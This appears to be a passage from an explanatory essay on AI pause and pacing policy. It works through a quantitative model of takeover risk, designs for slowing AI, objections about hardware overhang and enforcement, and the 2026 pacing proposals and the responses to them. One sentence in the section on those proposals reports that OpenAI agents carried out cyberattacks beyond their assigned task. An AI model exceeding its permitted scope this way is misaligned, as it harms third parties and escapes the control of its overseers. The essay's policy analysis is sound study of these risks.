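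Cutting a hazard 57-fold takes about 5.8 halvings. At the assumed productivity, a lab that puts all its computing power into safety needs 2.9 months for each halving, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. If research were half as productive, the work would take more than 34 months and miss the deadline. If productivity is below about 0.57 of the assumed level, no rule can achieve both the 57-fold cut and the deadline, and the regulator has to give up one of them.

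A lab that put everything into safety would never build the next system, so a workable rule needs more than this minimum. Gan has the lab spend a year on safety research alone and then follow its original development plan a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so by then the lab can match its original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and it uses the rest for safety. This rule fulfills both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumed. At 69 percent, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent for a lab that goes at full speed with the productivity Gan assumed.

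Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, but they lose only 13 percent of the value they would have received from the lab's AI services over five years, because the services are far more valuable later. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as assumed, seven and a half months of safety work would be enough to reach the same 8 percent risk, and customers would lose 4.1 percent. Gan does not convert risk into service value, and his measure does not separately count people who die waiting for treatments that AI might have helped to find.

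All of this rests on judgements. The AI Futures Project gave the 18 months and the 75 percent "for the sake of example", and Gan notes that Samotsvety, another forecasting group, put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent. Gan also had no measurement of how productive safety research is, so he worked from the AI Futures Project's guess that strict safety assessments would lower the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. He treated those assessments as a one-year pause and calculated how productive research would have to be to produce the same fall. The scenario can't show that a pause would work, because it assumes the benefit of a one-year pause. It is more useful for showing how much a regulator would gain from evidence about productivity.

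A monthly ceiling on the hazard also limits total risk less than it seems to. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77 percent. Under Gan's rule, the total risk is much lower because the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the very end.

Bostrom prefers a short pause once the dangerous system exists, but Gan's scenario favours an early one because its basic version assumes that knowledge gained from early systems stays fully useful for later ones. If stronger systems made research up to three times as productive and half of the early knowledge became useless, the best time to start a year-long pause would be about nine months into the period. Waiting until then would reduce the risk to 27 percent, only slightly lower than the 30 percent from pausing at once.

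### Choosing what to stop

Governments can slow AI without stopping all work on it, and the AI Futures Project suggests four ways to do this in the United States. The simplest is a temporary pause in which the leading companies use all their computing power to serve customers. They could not train stronger systems, though engineers could still make existing ones more efficient or store data for later. This would also leave no computing power for safety research.

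Alternatively, the government could reserve perhaps 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish the safety research, because inspectors can't easily tell it apart from work that makes AI more capable. A company has little reason to pass off one as the other if its rivals can read the results. The government could also restrict AI research to models at least nine months old, or have independent assessors estimate each company's risk and enforce a limit, such as 1 percent a month.

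These measures can raise the risk if the safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's scenario, reserving computing power would then raise it by 5.4 percentage points. Restricting capability research to older models would raise it by 16.8 points, because this adds most of the delay late in the period, when the systems in use are already very dangerous.

### Weaker systems and faster rivals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to agree on shared safety rules. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, replied in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would increase the danger.

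Belrose argued that researchers learn which safety methods work by trying them on real systems, and that during a pause they would have only weaker systems to study. This is a good objection to a pause that starts too early, but it is weaker the more researchers still have to learn from existing systems. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If he is right, researchers could make much better use of a pause now than in 2023.

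She also expected research to move underground or to countries with looser rules. A less careful developer might then reach dangerous capabilities first, which would be a substitute risk. Suppose that without a pause, a careful developer is sure to launch first, and the risk is 20 percent. With a pause, the risk falls to 10 percent if the careful developer still launches first, but rises to 40 percent if a reckless rival does. The pause then lowers the overall risk only if the rival has less than a one in three chance of launching first.

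The AI Futures Project replies that a pause by the leader slows its followers too. It puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models and methods and would have less to copy. American companies are also vulnerable to theft, so racing ahead might only give China the results sooner. A pause that companies used to improve their security could even lengthen the lead.

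This is a reasonable defence of a pause lasting some months, as long as the government is ready to end it when a rival gets close, but it gives little support to a longer one. The one-year estimate is a guess by people who favour slowing down, and a rival may be better at hiding its progress than they expect. The AI Futures Project itself believes that delays of several years would require an international agreement.

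### Hardware that piles up

Companies may keep buying chips during a pause and then use them all at once when it ends. Belrose feared that AI would then advance in a sudden jump, which would concentrate power and leave people no time to learn from intermediate systems. Bostrom also lists accumulated computing power as one way a pause can backfire, and the AI Futures Project calls it "dry tinder".

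Gan finds that the jump is not always harmful. In his scenario, a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because a lab with more computing power passes through the later stages faster and spends less time with very dangerous systems. This result assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed (ζ = 1). If faster steps are disproportionately dangerous, the accumulated hardware could make the pause increase the risk.

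Regulators can reduce the danger by controlling how development resumes. Under Gan's rule, the lab uses its extra computers for safety and returns to its original pace rather than a faster one. An adaptive speed limit would serve the same purpose. An international agreement is harder to protect, because a government that abandons it may also ignore the rules for resuming. The AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction," or destroying the computers if the agreement collapses. That might prevent the jump, but it would be very costly and would depend on governments carrying out the threat.

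### Who enforces a pause, and who ends it

As chips become cheaper and methods improve, more people can build a given system, so enforcing a long ban means watching more people. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that a lasting worldwide ban would probably need something like a world government. Such a government might be harder to remove than the danger it was meant to prevent. Bostrom describes the proposal in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a global ban, enforced by nations, on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms.

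A short pause at a few companies needs much less power to enforce. Auditors with access to company systems could check how the companies use their computers, and whistleblowers could report violations. The AI Futures Project admits that some designs for a pause are easier to abuse than others. A limit on risk depends on an assessor's judgement, which a government could use to punish a company it disliked, whereas a limit on computing applies to every company alike.

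Power may also become concentrated without a pause if one company or country builds far more capable AI than anyone else. Barnett's objection is therefore strongest against a ban that lasts for decades and covers everyone. For a year-long pause at a few large companies, it is mainly a reason to choose rules that officials can't apply selectively.

Barnett also warned that a pause might never end. He divided past moratoria into those that were soon lifted, such as the one on recombinant DNA, and those that became lasting bans, such as the ones on human cloning. Fear of blame may make officials slow to lift a pause, as it can make them slow to approve a drug. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, although Bostrom believes they want people to build superintelligence eventually.

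Defenders of a pause can answer the worry that it will become permanent by setting a date or a testable condition for ending it, though neither would bind a later government. When rivals are close behind, a pause may be more likely to end too soon than to become permanent. The AI Futures Project expects domestic rules to have a "fairly limited shelf-life" for this reason. A permanent halt is more likely under an international treaty, which removes the competition that would otherwise push governments to resume.

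### The pacing proposals of 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI deliberately. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies had begun using AI to help build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The Indian Express quotes him saying "even an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers use the time for alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

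Amodei proposed that companies admit permanent outside evaluators, and that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. He also wanted the US and other democratic governments to seek global coordination. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace AI development. Governments were less receptive. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

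In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how people build it. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build it first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

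As a first step, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The promise covers nothing else, so Anthropic can continue such research with older models. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the promise hopelessly inadequate. He considers a case in which six more generations of models lead to a critical level of capability.

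Six such waits total 84 days. Even if they ran back to back at the start of Gan's scenario and stopped all progress, they would lower the risk only from 75 to about 67 percent. The wait therefore does very little to gain time for safety research, though it may help show whether a company can follow such a rule. Anthropic describes it as an experiment and a small first step.

Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers the standards Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate".

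In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing its lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. Since the US lead is much shorter than that, he believes an international agreement is probably necessary.

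Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how quickly safety research works, which Gan had to assume. In Gan's scenario, lowering the risk from 75 to 10 percent would require a pause of nearly three years with safety research at its usual level, or more than six years if that research were half as productive. If the lab moved the computing it uses for capability research to safety research, the pause would last about 14 and a half months at the assumed productivity, or two and a half years at half that productivity.
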